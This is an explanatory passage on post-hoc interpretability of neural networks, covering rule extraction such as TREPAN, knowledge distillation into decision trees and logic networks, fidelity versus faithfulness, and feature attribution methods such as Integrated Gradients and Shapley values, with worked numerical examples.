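# Post-hoc interpretability of trained neural networks: methods, goals and the link to knowledge transfer

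## What does it mean to explain a neural network after training?

Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network that was not designed to be readable. Such a network may sort X-rays or score loan applications very accurately even though the engineers who trained it cannot explain any single output. Some post-hoc methods change the input and record how the output changes, some examine the numbers inside the network, and some fit a simpler model to the network's outputs. The main alternative is an intrinsically interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, whose structure serves as the explanation. Part of the field grew out of knowledge transfer, the practice of passing what a trained network has learned to another model. Engineers first adopted this practice for reasons other than interpretability.

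### The parts of a network

3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from a mathematics education channel, describes a network for recognising handwritten digits that is small enough to set out in full. The input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers between 0 and 1. They feed a layer of 16 units, or neurons. That layer feeds another 16, and those feed 10 output neurons, one per digit. The two layers in the middle are the hidden layers. Each neuron holds a single number, its activation, which depends on all the activations in the layer before:

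a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The w's are weights, one for each connection. A high activation in the earlier neuron raises this neuron's activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The bias b shifts the level at which the neuron becomes active, and σ maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. The network has 13,002 weights and biases. These are fixed once training ends, so only the activations change from image to image.

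Most classifiers treat the last layer a little differently. They leave its sums as raw scores, called logits, and turn them into probabilities with a function called softmax. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the formula, which with its one scaling constant at the normal value of 1 is:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and qᵢ is its probability. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A stroke of ink can therefore make "3" more probable either by raising the logit for 3 or by lowering the logit for 8, so an explanation must state which logit or probability it explains.

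A gradient lists the rates at which one quantity changes as each of several other numbers changes slightly. In training, the quantity is the cost, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, and the other numbers are the weights and biases. 3Blue1Brown explains that the gradient for the digit network has 13,002 entries, and that each training step uses them to nudge every weight and bias so that the cost falls. After training, the same calculation can be done with the weights fixed, the logit for 3 as the quantity and the 784 pixels as the other numbers. The gradient then shows which pixels would move that logit most if changed slightly.

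Language models have the same parts on a much larger scale. Their inputs are pieces of text called tokens, and their logits rank the candidates for the next token.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone with the digit network's file can print all 13,002 numbers and work through the arithmetic for a given image. Doing so reproduces the network's answer but doesn't explain why the network gave it.

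3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The hope was that its first hidden layer would pick out small edges and its second would assemble them into loops and lines. The trained network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but the weights into its first hidden layer look "almost random", and it confidently classifies an image of pure noise as a 5. This is one small network of an old type, and the first layers of larger networks can be easier to interpret. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) observes that nearly all deep networks trained on photographs develop first-layer units that respond to stripes at a given angle or to blobs of colour.

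Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, point out that one can see what causes an activation in the first hidden layer and how an activation in the last hidden layer affects the output. For the layers between, both causes and effects are hard to describe in recognisable terms. A unit's effect also depends on the activations of all the other units in its layer, so studying units one at a time reveals little. A network may also base its decision on a very large number of weak regularities, some true of the world and some accidents of the training sample, and the weights don't show which are which.

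Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, attribute the difficulty to the length of the explanation required. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list for Go, and any short list leaves out rules that still matter a good deal. A network that plays Go well must contain that complexity. People understand the few pages of code that train such a network, but they lack an equally compact account of the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may find one, and they propose a demanding test for it, which is whether an engineer could use it to write a working network without any training. Most post-hoc methods are much less ambitious. They try to explain one decision or one recurring behaviour, and that explanation may be short even if no short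 account of the whole network exists.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Researchers have used "interpretable" to mean several different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) sorted these meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what people can learn from a model besides its predictions.

Transparency comes at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The digit network is not simulatable, because one image takes nearly 13,000 multiplications, or about a day and a half of work at ten seconds each. Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic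 transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton argues that trees and linear models are not always more transparent than neural networks. A tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions before each answer may have a million endpoints, so a person can follow any single prediction but not take in the whole model. Lipton therefore separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction, and argues that a deep enough tree, or an unwieldy enough rule list, can be less transparent than a compact network. The weights of a linear model can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency, so a reader who takes the weight at face value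 may get the direction of the relationship wrong.

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's decision with something like a sentence, a picture or a set of similar cases, without tracing the mechanism that produced it. People are interpretable only in this sense. They give reasons for what they do without describing what their neurons did, and the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. Post-hoc explanation appeals to engineers because they can keep their most accurate model and explain it later. Lipton worries that a method tuned to satisfy its audience can produce explanations that are convincing but wrong.

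The division is useful but, as Lipton says, not absolute, since some techniques applied after training try to establish what particular parameters do, which is a question about transparency. Attention weights, the numbers many networks compute to decide how much each part of the input contributes to the next step, are also hard to classify. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) classes them as intrinsic, because the network produces them as part of its own computation, but discusses them alongside post-hoc heat maps. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses attention as a warning, because researchers took it for a built-in explanation and later work cast doubt on that. "Post-hoc" is best taken to mean that a method is applied after training, however deep into the network its explanation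 goes.

Researchers define "interpretability" and "explainability" in different ways. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) tabulates more than a dozen sets of definitions. Some writers in the table treat the two terms as synonyms, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "explanation" only for a second model built to replicate most of what a black box does.

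### How the methods differ

Innani and colleagues reviewed over 100 studies of networks that analyse tissue slides, and classified interpretability methods along independent axes. One axis separates intrinsic from post-hoc methods. Another is scope, since a local explanation covers one case, such as a single slide, while a global one covers the model's behaviour across a whole population. Local explanations are easier to keep short, but Frosst and Hinton object that every new region of the input space needs a new one.

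Finally, methods differ in how much access to the network they need. Some need only its outputs. For example, an analyst can cover part of an image, run the network again and record how the output changes. This works even on a vendor's closed product, but it can take thousands of runs per slide. Other methods need gradients or activations, so the analyst must have the network itself and know how it is built. In pathology, most methods are post-hoc, local and dependent on the network's internals.

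Methods also differ in the output they give the reader, which *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists as a separate criterion. The invented examples below are for an image that the digit network has classified as a 3.

| Form | What the reader gets | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A number for each input feature or training example | A heat map over the 784 pixels |
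| Examples | Other cases that the network treats alike | The five training images with the closest activations |
| Rules | If–then statements | "If the left edge is blank and the centre is dark, then 3" |
| Concepts | A human idea matched to a pattern of activations | A measure of "open curve" in the second hidden layer |
| Circuits | The neurons and connections that carry a computation | Four neurons that together separate 3 from 8 |
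| Words | A sentence or a chain of reasoning | "Two curves, both open on the left" |

The form of an explanation does not show which method produced it. For example, two heat maps of the same image can look alike even though one was computed from gradients and the other by covering patches of the image, and the two methods rest on different assumptions.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

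Suppose a bank uses a network to approve or refuse loans and, without the bank knowing, the output depends almost entirely on the applicant's postcode. An analyst fits a small decision tree to the network's outputs, using income and existing debt but not postcode. Because richer people in the area live in certain postcodes, the tree gives the same answer as the network for 960 of 1,000 applicants. Its fidelity, the rate of agreement with the model it copies, is 96%. The tree is also plausible, because the loan officers would have considered income and debt themselves. But it is not faithful, because the network does not use income or debt. This shows in the 40 disagreements, such as when the tree approves a well-paid applicant in a poor postcode and the network refuses them. If the bank opened a branch in a town where rich and poor share postcodes, the tree and the network would agree much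 less often. An explanation that named the postcode would have been faithful, but the officers might not have believed it.

In a real example of this gap, Frosst and Hinton trained a decision tree to mimic a network's outputs and said that the tree "works in a completely different way". Jacovi and Goldberg show that people still treat fidelity as evidence of faithfulness because they assume that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, an assumption that the loan case contradicts. High fidelity is still worth having, and *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees that stand in for a black box, makes it a condition of use. But high fidelity supports claims about what the network will output and isn't enough to establish why.

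Plausibility is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the network would not need the explanation. They imagine a criminal court judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst combination of plausibility and faithfulness. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because simplifying always loses something, and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input.

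Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls the faithfulness of explanations an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They rely instead on proxy measures, whose results vary across tasks and models. Although researchers can print every weight and activation, they have no agreed way to decide which description of those numbers counts as the network's reasoning.

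### Three senses of knowledge transfer

Hinton and colleagues noticed that people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a different model could hold the same knowledge. They proposed thinking of knowledge as the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. Another network can then acquire it by training on the first one's outputs, a procedure they named distillation, which is usually used to produce a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Under their definition, a copy needs only fidelity to the original's outputs. This suits an engineer who wants to cut computing costs, but it suits explanation less well, since the bank's tree would count as holding nearly all of the network's knowledge.

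Transfer from a network to a readable model works in much the same way, except that the student is a tree or a set of rules. *NeuroRule* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that scores candidate rule sets by their agreement with a network's predictions and ignores the original labels, so a good rule set should also reproduce the network's errors.

The student can also be a person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted patterns from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. No grandmaster can absorb the network's whole mapping, so the researchers looked for concepts, which they define as units of knowledge, that were small enough to pass on and useful for solving a task.

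Transfer learning differs from distillation, which keeps the task the same and trains a student that need not share any weights with its teacher. In transfer learning, an engineer copies the first few layers of a trained network, weights included, into a new network, starts the other layers at random and trains on a new task. The copied layers can be frozen or left free to change. Yosinski and colleagues tried this between two halves of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 500 categories in each half. When the copied layers were frozen, the first two transferred with almost no loss, and later layers did worse. The new network is no easier to interpret than the old one.

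## How did copying a network into a simpler model become a way to explain it?

Copying a network into a simpler model has two origins. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers tried to turn trained networks into rules that people could read, which they called rule extraction. In the 2000s, engineers began to copy large models into smaller ones that needed less computing power, and had no particular interest in reading the result. Both groups came to use much the same procedure, running the original model on many inputs and training a second model on its outputs. Frosst and Hinton's 2017 decision tree drew on both lines of work.

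### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates rule extraction with a network small enough to solve by hand. It has five inputs, each either true (1) or false (0), and its output is 1 whenever

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0

Three rules describe this network exactly. The output is 1 if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all true, if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false, or if x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false. In the second rule, for example, the specified inputs give a total of 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and x₃ can only raise it, so the rule holds whatever the other inputs are. Without the condition on x₅, the total could fall to −3 and the rule would be wrong.

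Any network with true-or-false inputs and a fixed list of classes has an exact description of this kind, but finding it is hard. Each input can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

Many early methods shortened the search by using the weights. They treated each hidden and output unit as a small network like the one above, extracted rules for it, and chained the rules together. Within a single unit, the sign of a weight shows which way an input can move the unit's output, so a search needs to consider each input in only one of its two forms. This reduces the number of possible rules from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ.

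This saving depends on every unit being either fully on or fully off, but Craven points out that hidden units often take values in between. The rules for a hidden unit are also hard to read unless the unit stands for something recognisable, and large networks produced long rule sets even when what they had learned was no more complicated than what small networks had learned. Some researchers used special training methods that pushed the weights towards a few fixed values. Craven objects that this avoids the problem, since the network that predicts best may not have been trained that way.

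Other methods described the output directly in terms of the inputs, and the simplest only had to run the network. In a 1988 method that Craven attributes to Saito and Nakano, a program proposed a rule, set the inputs to match it and checked which class the network output. To keep the search short, the program limited the number of conditions in a rule, so it could accept a rule that lacked a condition the network depended on. Thrun's 1995 method accepted only valid rules, by calculating the range of activations that each rule allowed. But it again needed the network's weights, and many of its rules were too narrow to be useful. In Craven's assessment, the methods that worked on the widest range of networks handled large problems worst.

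### TREPAN

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as a learning problem instead of a search for rules. Their algorithm, TREPAN, trains a decision tree on labels from the network. They call the network an oracle, meaning that the algorithm can run it on any input and record the class. TREPAN does not use the network's weights, so it can also extract trees from other opaque models, such as classifiers that compare each new case with stored ones.

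The algorithm first replaces every label in the training data with the network's output, so if the network misclassifies a patient, the tree learns the same mistake.

TREPAN then grows the tree, which is where being able to query the network matters most. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm has less data at each successive level. If 300 patients pass through five even splits, about nine remain at each node, too few to choose the next split reliably. TREPAN makes up new cases and runs the network on them until it has at least 1,000 cases at the node. Each new case must satisfy all the tests on the path to that node. Within that constraint, TREPAN draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data. Craven's reason is that there may be no small tree that matches the network everywhere, so the tree should match best on the kinds of cases likely to occur. Because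 TREPAN draws each feature separately, it ignores correlations between features, such as between age and blood pressure. The version in Craven's thesis partly corrects for this by re-estimating the distributions at nodes where the data look significantly different.

Most tree-learning algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node n has the highest value of

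f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the fraction of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the fraction of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose that 40% of cases reach node A, where agreement is 95%, and 10% reach node B, where agreement is 60%. Then f is 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B, so TREPAN expands B first. The product is the share of all cases on which the tree disagrees with the network at that node. Growing the tree in this order means that a user who wants a smaller tree can stop early and still have the splits that looked most useful.

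Each split in a TREPAN tree is an m-of-n test, which a case passes if at least m of n conditions hold. For example, a test that requires at least two of age over 60, chest pain and high cholesterol would take several ordinary splits to express. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one. It keeps the additions that best separate the network's classes.

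A node becomes a leaf when the algorithm is confident that nearly all the cases reaching it belong to one class. If p is the true share of the most common class, the condition is

P(p < 1 − ε) < δ

and Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. Craven's thesis derives the number of cases this requires when every case so far has had the same class, which is z²(1 − ε)/ε. With z = 1.645, the value for 95% confidence, that comes to about 52 cases. The user can also limit the size of the tree, and in the experiments the limit was 15 splits.

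Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart-disease records, two kinds of DNA sequence and voting records from the US Congress. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard algorithm, to train decision trees directly on the true labels. All figures except tree sizes are percentages of test cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN |
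|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. Much of the improvement probably came from the extra cases, which were labelled by a network that had already generalised well. The m-of-n tests cannot be the whole reason, because another algorithm that uses them but learns from the true labels reached only 74.6% on heart disease.

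On the promoter task, the tree's fidelity was lower than its accuracy. Because the task has two classes, the percentages in the table imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 6% of the sequences, and the reverse was true on about 9%. Both groups are errors if the tree is used to find out what the network does, although someone who wanted only good predictions would be happy with the 6%.

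Craven and Shavlik also argued that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they judged this by tree size and did not test readers. An m-of-n test takes longer to read than a single condition. When they counted every condition inside the splits, their heart-disease trees averaged 20.8 conditions, slightly more than the 17.5 for C4.5.

### Compression and distillation

The second line of work began with ensembles, which combine the predictions of hundreds or thousands of separate models and were often the most accurate models. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil pointed out in *Model Compression* (2006) that ensembles were too slow or too large for a search engine, a handheld computer or a hearing aid. They presented a way to compress an ensemble into a smaller and faster model, usually with little loss of performance.

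Hinton and colleagues developed this idea into distillation in 2015. Their main observation was that a network's output contains more than its top answer. A network that classifies a picture as a dog also gives probabilities to "cat" and "car", and the relative size of those probabilities carries information about which classes the network treats as similar. A student that trains on labels alone never sees it. Unfortunately, a confident network makes these probabilities so small that they have almost no effect on the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

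qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the logits for dog, cat and car are 6, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, which gives the ordinary softmax, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At a temperature of 3, they are about 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. The order is the same, but the student now has a probability well above zero to match for every class. These softened probabilities are called soft targets, and ordinary labels are called hard targets.

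The student usually trains on both. Its loss, or cost, can be written as

L = α T² H(p, q) + (1 − α) H(y, q′)

Here p is the teacher's softened output, q is the student's output at the same temperature T, q′ is the student's output at temperature 1, and y is the true label. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. The constant α sets the balance between teacher and labels, and Hinton and colleagues found that it should be close to 1. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft targets, which shrink in proportion to 1/T². Without it, the teacher's part of the loss would have only a ninth of its intended influence at a temperature of 3.

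*Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) explains that raising the temperature without limit amounts to training the student to match the teacher's logits directly. Softening also helps only up to a point in practice. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) warns that when the teacher is too accurate and too confident, its soft targets begin to look like hard ones, which makes distillation pointless.

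*Distilling Model Knowledge* defines distillation broadly, as the transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. By that definition, a network can be distilled into a decision tree, which is convenient because people can read it.

### Distilling a network into a decision tree

Frosst and Hinton designed a tree that could learn from soft targets. Each inner node holds a filter w, with one weight for each pixel, and a bias b. For an image x, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

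p(x) = σ(β(x·w + b))

where σ is the same squashing function as in a neuron and β controls how sharp the decision is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the way. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every digit, which it gives to any image that arrives.

The branches are probabilities instead of yes-or-no tests, so a small change to any weight changes the output slightly, and the tree can learn by gradient descent like a network. An engineer chooses the depth and trains all the nodes at once, whereas ordinary tree algorithms choose one split at a time. Training moves each leaf's probabilities towards the target, in proportion to how likely the image is to reach that leaf. Frosst and Hinton had to penalise nodes that sent almost every image the same way, because training otherwise tended to get stuck.

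The tree classifies an image using the prediction at the most probable leaf, and the explanation is the list of filters on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve every inner node, and a tree of depth 8 has 255 of them.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the labels and the network's outputs. Distillation closed about half of the gap, though the tree still made roughly four times as many errors as the network. Frosst and Hinton do not report how often the tree and the network agreed, but the accuracies imply that they did so on between about 96.0% and 97.6% of test images.

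Some of the nodes are easy to read. One node near the bottom of a smaller tree only has to separate 3 from 8, and its filter picks out the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree trained on positions from the game Connect Four, the first filter separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But a path through the depth-8 digit tree contains eight filters of 784 weights each, or 6,272 numbers, which people can understand only because they form pictures. Frosst and Hinton also tried a dataset of printed letters, in which the inputs are numerical measurements and the filters cannot be viewed as pictures. Distillation raised the tree's accuracy on this dataset from 78.0% to 81.0%, far below the 95.9% of the networks it was trained to imitate.

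An ordinary decision tree has simpler nodes, since each one compares a single pixel with a threshold. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained such trees to predict a network's logits. This turns classification into regression, because the tree predicts ten numbers for each image, which a softmax then converts into probabilities. They limited the trees to a depth of 10 because they judged deeper ones extremely hard for people to follow.

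At that depth, the distilled tree classified 86.55% of MNIST images correctly, against 84.50% for the best tree trained on labels. The network classified 99.25% correctly, so it and the distilled tree gave different answers on at least 12.7% of the images. Removing the depth limit raised the distilled tree's accuracy only to 88.28%. On Connect Four, the distilled tree reached 73.42%, compared with 70.44% for a tree trained without distillation and 86.62% for the network.

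The soft tree does much better on digits, probably because every node can use the whole image. That makes each step harder to read, but the ordinary tree isn't obviously a better explanation. A rule about the darkness of one pixel is easy to follow but gives little information about the shape of a digit. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease trees avoided this problem because age and cholesterol are meaningful on their own.

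### From a replacement to an explanation

Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network. After training, the tree makes the decisions, so its filters explain the model in use. In post-hoc explanation, the network more often stays in use, and people study the student as a surrogate model to learn about the network. TREPAN's trees can be used this way, so the explanatory use is older than distillation. Distillation added a better way to train the student.

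The change of purpose affects what counts as a good student. An engineer who plans to deploy the student wants it to be accurate, even where the teacher is wrong. Hinton and colleagues recommend training on the true labels as well as the teacher's outputs, because a small student cannot match the teacher exactly and they found it helpful for the student to err towards the correct answer. Correcting the teacher would be a fault in a surrogate, which is meant to show how the teacher behaves. Suppose that a network overlooks a certain kind of fracture in X-rays. A student that has also seen the true labels may learn to recognise it, and a doctor who reads the student will then not find out about the network's weakness. A surrogate should therefore learn only from the network's outputs, as TREPAN's trees do, and be judged by its fidelity to the network rather than its accuracy.

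A surrogate also has to be small, because a tree with thousands of nodes explains little. A deployed student, by contrast, can be as large as the hardware allows. Craven accepted that for difficult problems there may be no tree that is both simple and close to the network. One alternative is to copy the network only in a small region, as LIME does by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs around one input.

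*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies published between 2017 and mid-2025 that used rules, trees, logic or similar structures to explain or constrain deep networks. Only 79 extracted such a structure from a network after training. Such extraction work has levelled off since 2020, while researchers have increasingly built the structures into the network or its training. The review lists problems with extracted rules and trees that would have been familiar to Craven: short rule sets miss unusual cases, long ones are unreadable, trees can change considerably after a small change in the data, and an extracted model may need replacing when the inputs shift.

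### Rule sets and logic networks in 2026

Researchers continue to extract readable models from networks, including in two projects from 2026. One, *NeuroRule*, uses an evolutionary search, which the researchers tested on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. The search starts with 100 rule sets and, over 200 generations, recombines and alters the ones that agree best with the network. The rules compare features with thresholds or with each other. If several rules apply to a patient, the rule set predicts the class with the most total weight.

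When agreement with the network was the only goal, the rule sets became very long, averaging 132 conditions in one heart-disease experiment. When the researchers also rewarded short rule sets, the average fell to 7 conditions, which a doctor could check in a few minutes. Accuracy on the true labels fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%, compared with 88.8% for the network.

It is less clear how well the rules describe the network. *NeuroRule* reports accuracy on the true labels but not fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network. In another experiment, the researchers used the middle 95% of the heart-disease data to produce the network and the rules, then tested both on patients with more extreme values. The rules were right 85.7% of the time and the network 71.9%. *NeuroRule* presents this as a sign that the rules capture general principles, which may well be true. But it also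 means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 13.8% of these patients. A hospital that used the network and read the rules to understand it would be misled about how the network treats its most unusual patients.

The researchers also tried extracting rules without the original data, by running the network on random inputs within each feature's range. In the first heart-disease experiment, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. They suggest that the network's outputs are unreliable where it had little training data, which is where random inputs often fall. If so, Craven's decision to generate cases that resemble the real data seems sensible, although it requires some real data.

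In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) used a student model built from logic gates. Its first layer turns measurements into true-or-false conditions, later layers combine these in pairs with operations such as AND and OR, and the last layer counts how many results support each class. For one patient with hepatitis C, the network counted 8 results for disease and 7 for health, and Suh and Jha could trace the 8 back to thresholds on three liver enzymes.

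They tested four ways of applying distillation on 20 tabular datasets, with ordinary networks as teachers, and averaged accuracy over classes so that rare classes counted as much as common ones. The best result was on a liver-disease dataset, where the student's accuracy rose from 59.38% to 74.93%. On a stroke dataset, all four methods made the student worse. On a dataset of heart patients, the best student scored 86.62%, beating its teacher's 83.80%. But on printed letters, the teacher reached 97.00% and the best student only 75.46%.

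Picking the best of four methods after seeing the test results makes distillation look more reliable than it is. In the version that Suh and Jha treat as their main one, distillation raised accuracy on 10 datasets, lowered it on 8 and made no difference on 2. They don't report fidelity either, but they have less need to. They cite Rudin's argument that explanations of black-box models are often unreliable where the stakes are high, and they discard the teacher after training. The account of the hepatitis patient therefore applies to the logic network that made the decision, and may not be true of the teacher.

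Both projects used small networks. The *NeuroRule* network had 48 hidden units, and Suh and Jha's teachers had layers of 128. All the data came in tables, and *NeuroRule* leaves images and text for future work. Most columns in these tables have a meaning of their own, such as a blood test result, but a token in a language model can mean different things in different sentences. Short rules about individual inputs would therefore probably describe a language model poorly, however well the search for them worked.

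## Which inputs and training examples drove a prediction?

Extracted trees and rule sets describe how a network behaves across many inputs. Attribution methods explain a single prediction by scoring how much each input feature or training example contributed to it. A feature's contribution only makes sense in comparison with an input that lacks the feature, but most networks cannot run when a feature is missing. Nearly every method therefore needs a substitute for the missing feature, and the scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the substitute.

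### A worked example

Suppose that a model predicts the length of a journey, in minutes, as

f = 10 + 20A + 10B + 6AB

where A is traffic, from 0 (empty roads) to 1 (rush hour), and B is rain, from 0 (dry) to 1 (heavy). The prediction is 46 minutes for a rush-hour journey in heavy rain and 10 minutes for a dry journey on empty roads. Anyone can read this formula, so there is no doubt about what the model computes. Yet there are several reasonable ways to divide the 36 extra minutes between traffic and rain, because 6 of them appear only when both are present.

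### Gradients and gradient × input

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the output with respect to each feature. This is 20 + 6B for traffic and 10 + 6A for rain, which gives 26 and 16 for the rainy rush-hour journey. Reducing traffic by 0.01 would therefore cut the prediction by 0.26 minutes. The gradient needs no stand-in for a missing feature, because it only concerns tiny changes to the actual input. For the same reason, it doesn't divide the 36 minutes between traffic and rain.

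Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here φᵢ is the attribution to feature i. Both features equal 1, so the scores are again 26 and 16. They add up to 42, which is 6 too many, because each score includes the whole interaction between traffic and rain. A "missing" feature now has the value zero, and the method assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same down to zero. Zero can be an arbitrary choice. For example, if a model adds a fixed amount per degree of temperature, the temperature's score on a 20°C day is nearly twice as high in Fahrenheit as in Celsius, although the predictions are identical.

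The slope at the input can also be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, with a gradient of only 0.034. Both gradient methods would therefore assign x little importance. Networks often have such flat regions, for example where a classifier's predicted probability is already close to 1.

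### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient over a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, and the average is multiplied by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

In the journey example, traffic and rain both equal α at a fraction α of the way along the line. The gradient for traffic is 20 + 6α, which averages 23 along the line, and the gradient for rain is 10 + 6α, which averages 13. These add up to 36, the difference between the output and the baseline output. Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to exactly this difference, a property called completeness. In the flat-curve example, x receives the full 0.993. Software typically approximates the integral by computing the gradient at 20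 to 300 points along the line.

A missing feature is one that has its baseline value, so the analyst has to choose a baseline. If the baseline is a dry rush-hour journey instead of a dry journey on empty roads, traffic scores 0 and rain scores 16. Both sets of scores are correct, but each explains the difference from its own baseline. Choosing a baseline is harder for images, because no picture obviously represents missing features. With an all-black baseline, a pixel that is black in the image always scores zero, so a black cat's fur would get no credit for the label "cat". Sarpong and Commey consider this baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture.

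The attributions also depend on the path. Starting from empty, dry roads, adding full traffic and then rain would give traffic 20 and rain 16. Adding the rain first would give traffic 26 and rain 10. The total is 36 either way. The straight line raises both features together, so it splits the interaction evenly between them.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, and records how far the output falls:

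φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Without traffic the prediction is 20 minutes, so traffic scores 46 − 20 = 26. Without rain it is 30, so rain scores 16. To remove a feature, the analyst replaces it with something else, such as a grey patch, and leaves the other features unchanged. The scores overshoot here because removing either feature also removes their interaction, which counts it twice. They can fall short when features duplicate each other. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering one may barely change the probability of "dog", so each dog scores close to zero even though the prediction depends on at least one being there.

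Shapley values take account of the other features being absent too. They come from a 1953 paper in which Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings among its members. The idea is to add the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and to average what each one adds. Traffic adds 20 minutes if it comes first and 26 if it comes after rain, which averages 23. Rain adds 10 or 16, which averages 13. For d features, with N standing for the full set, the formula is

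φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

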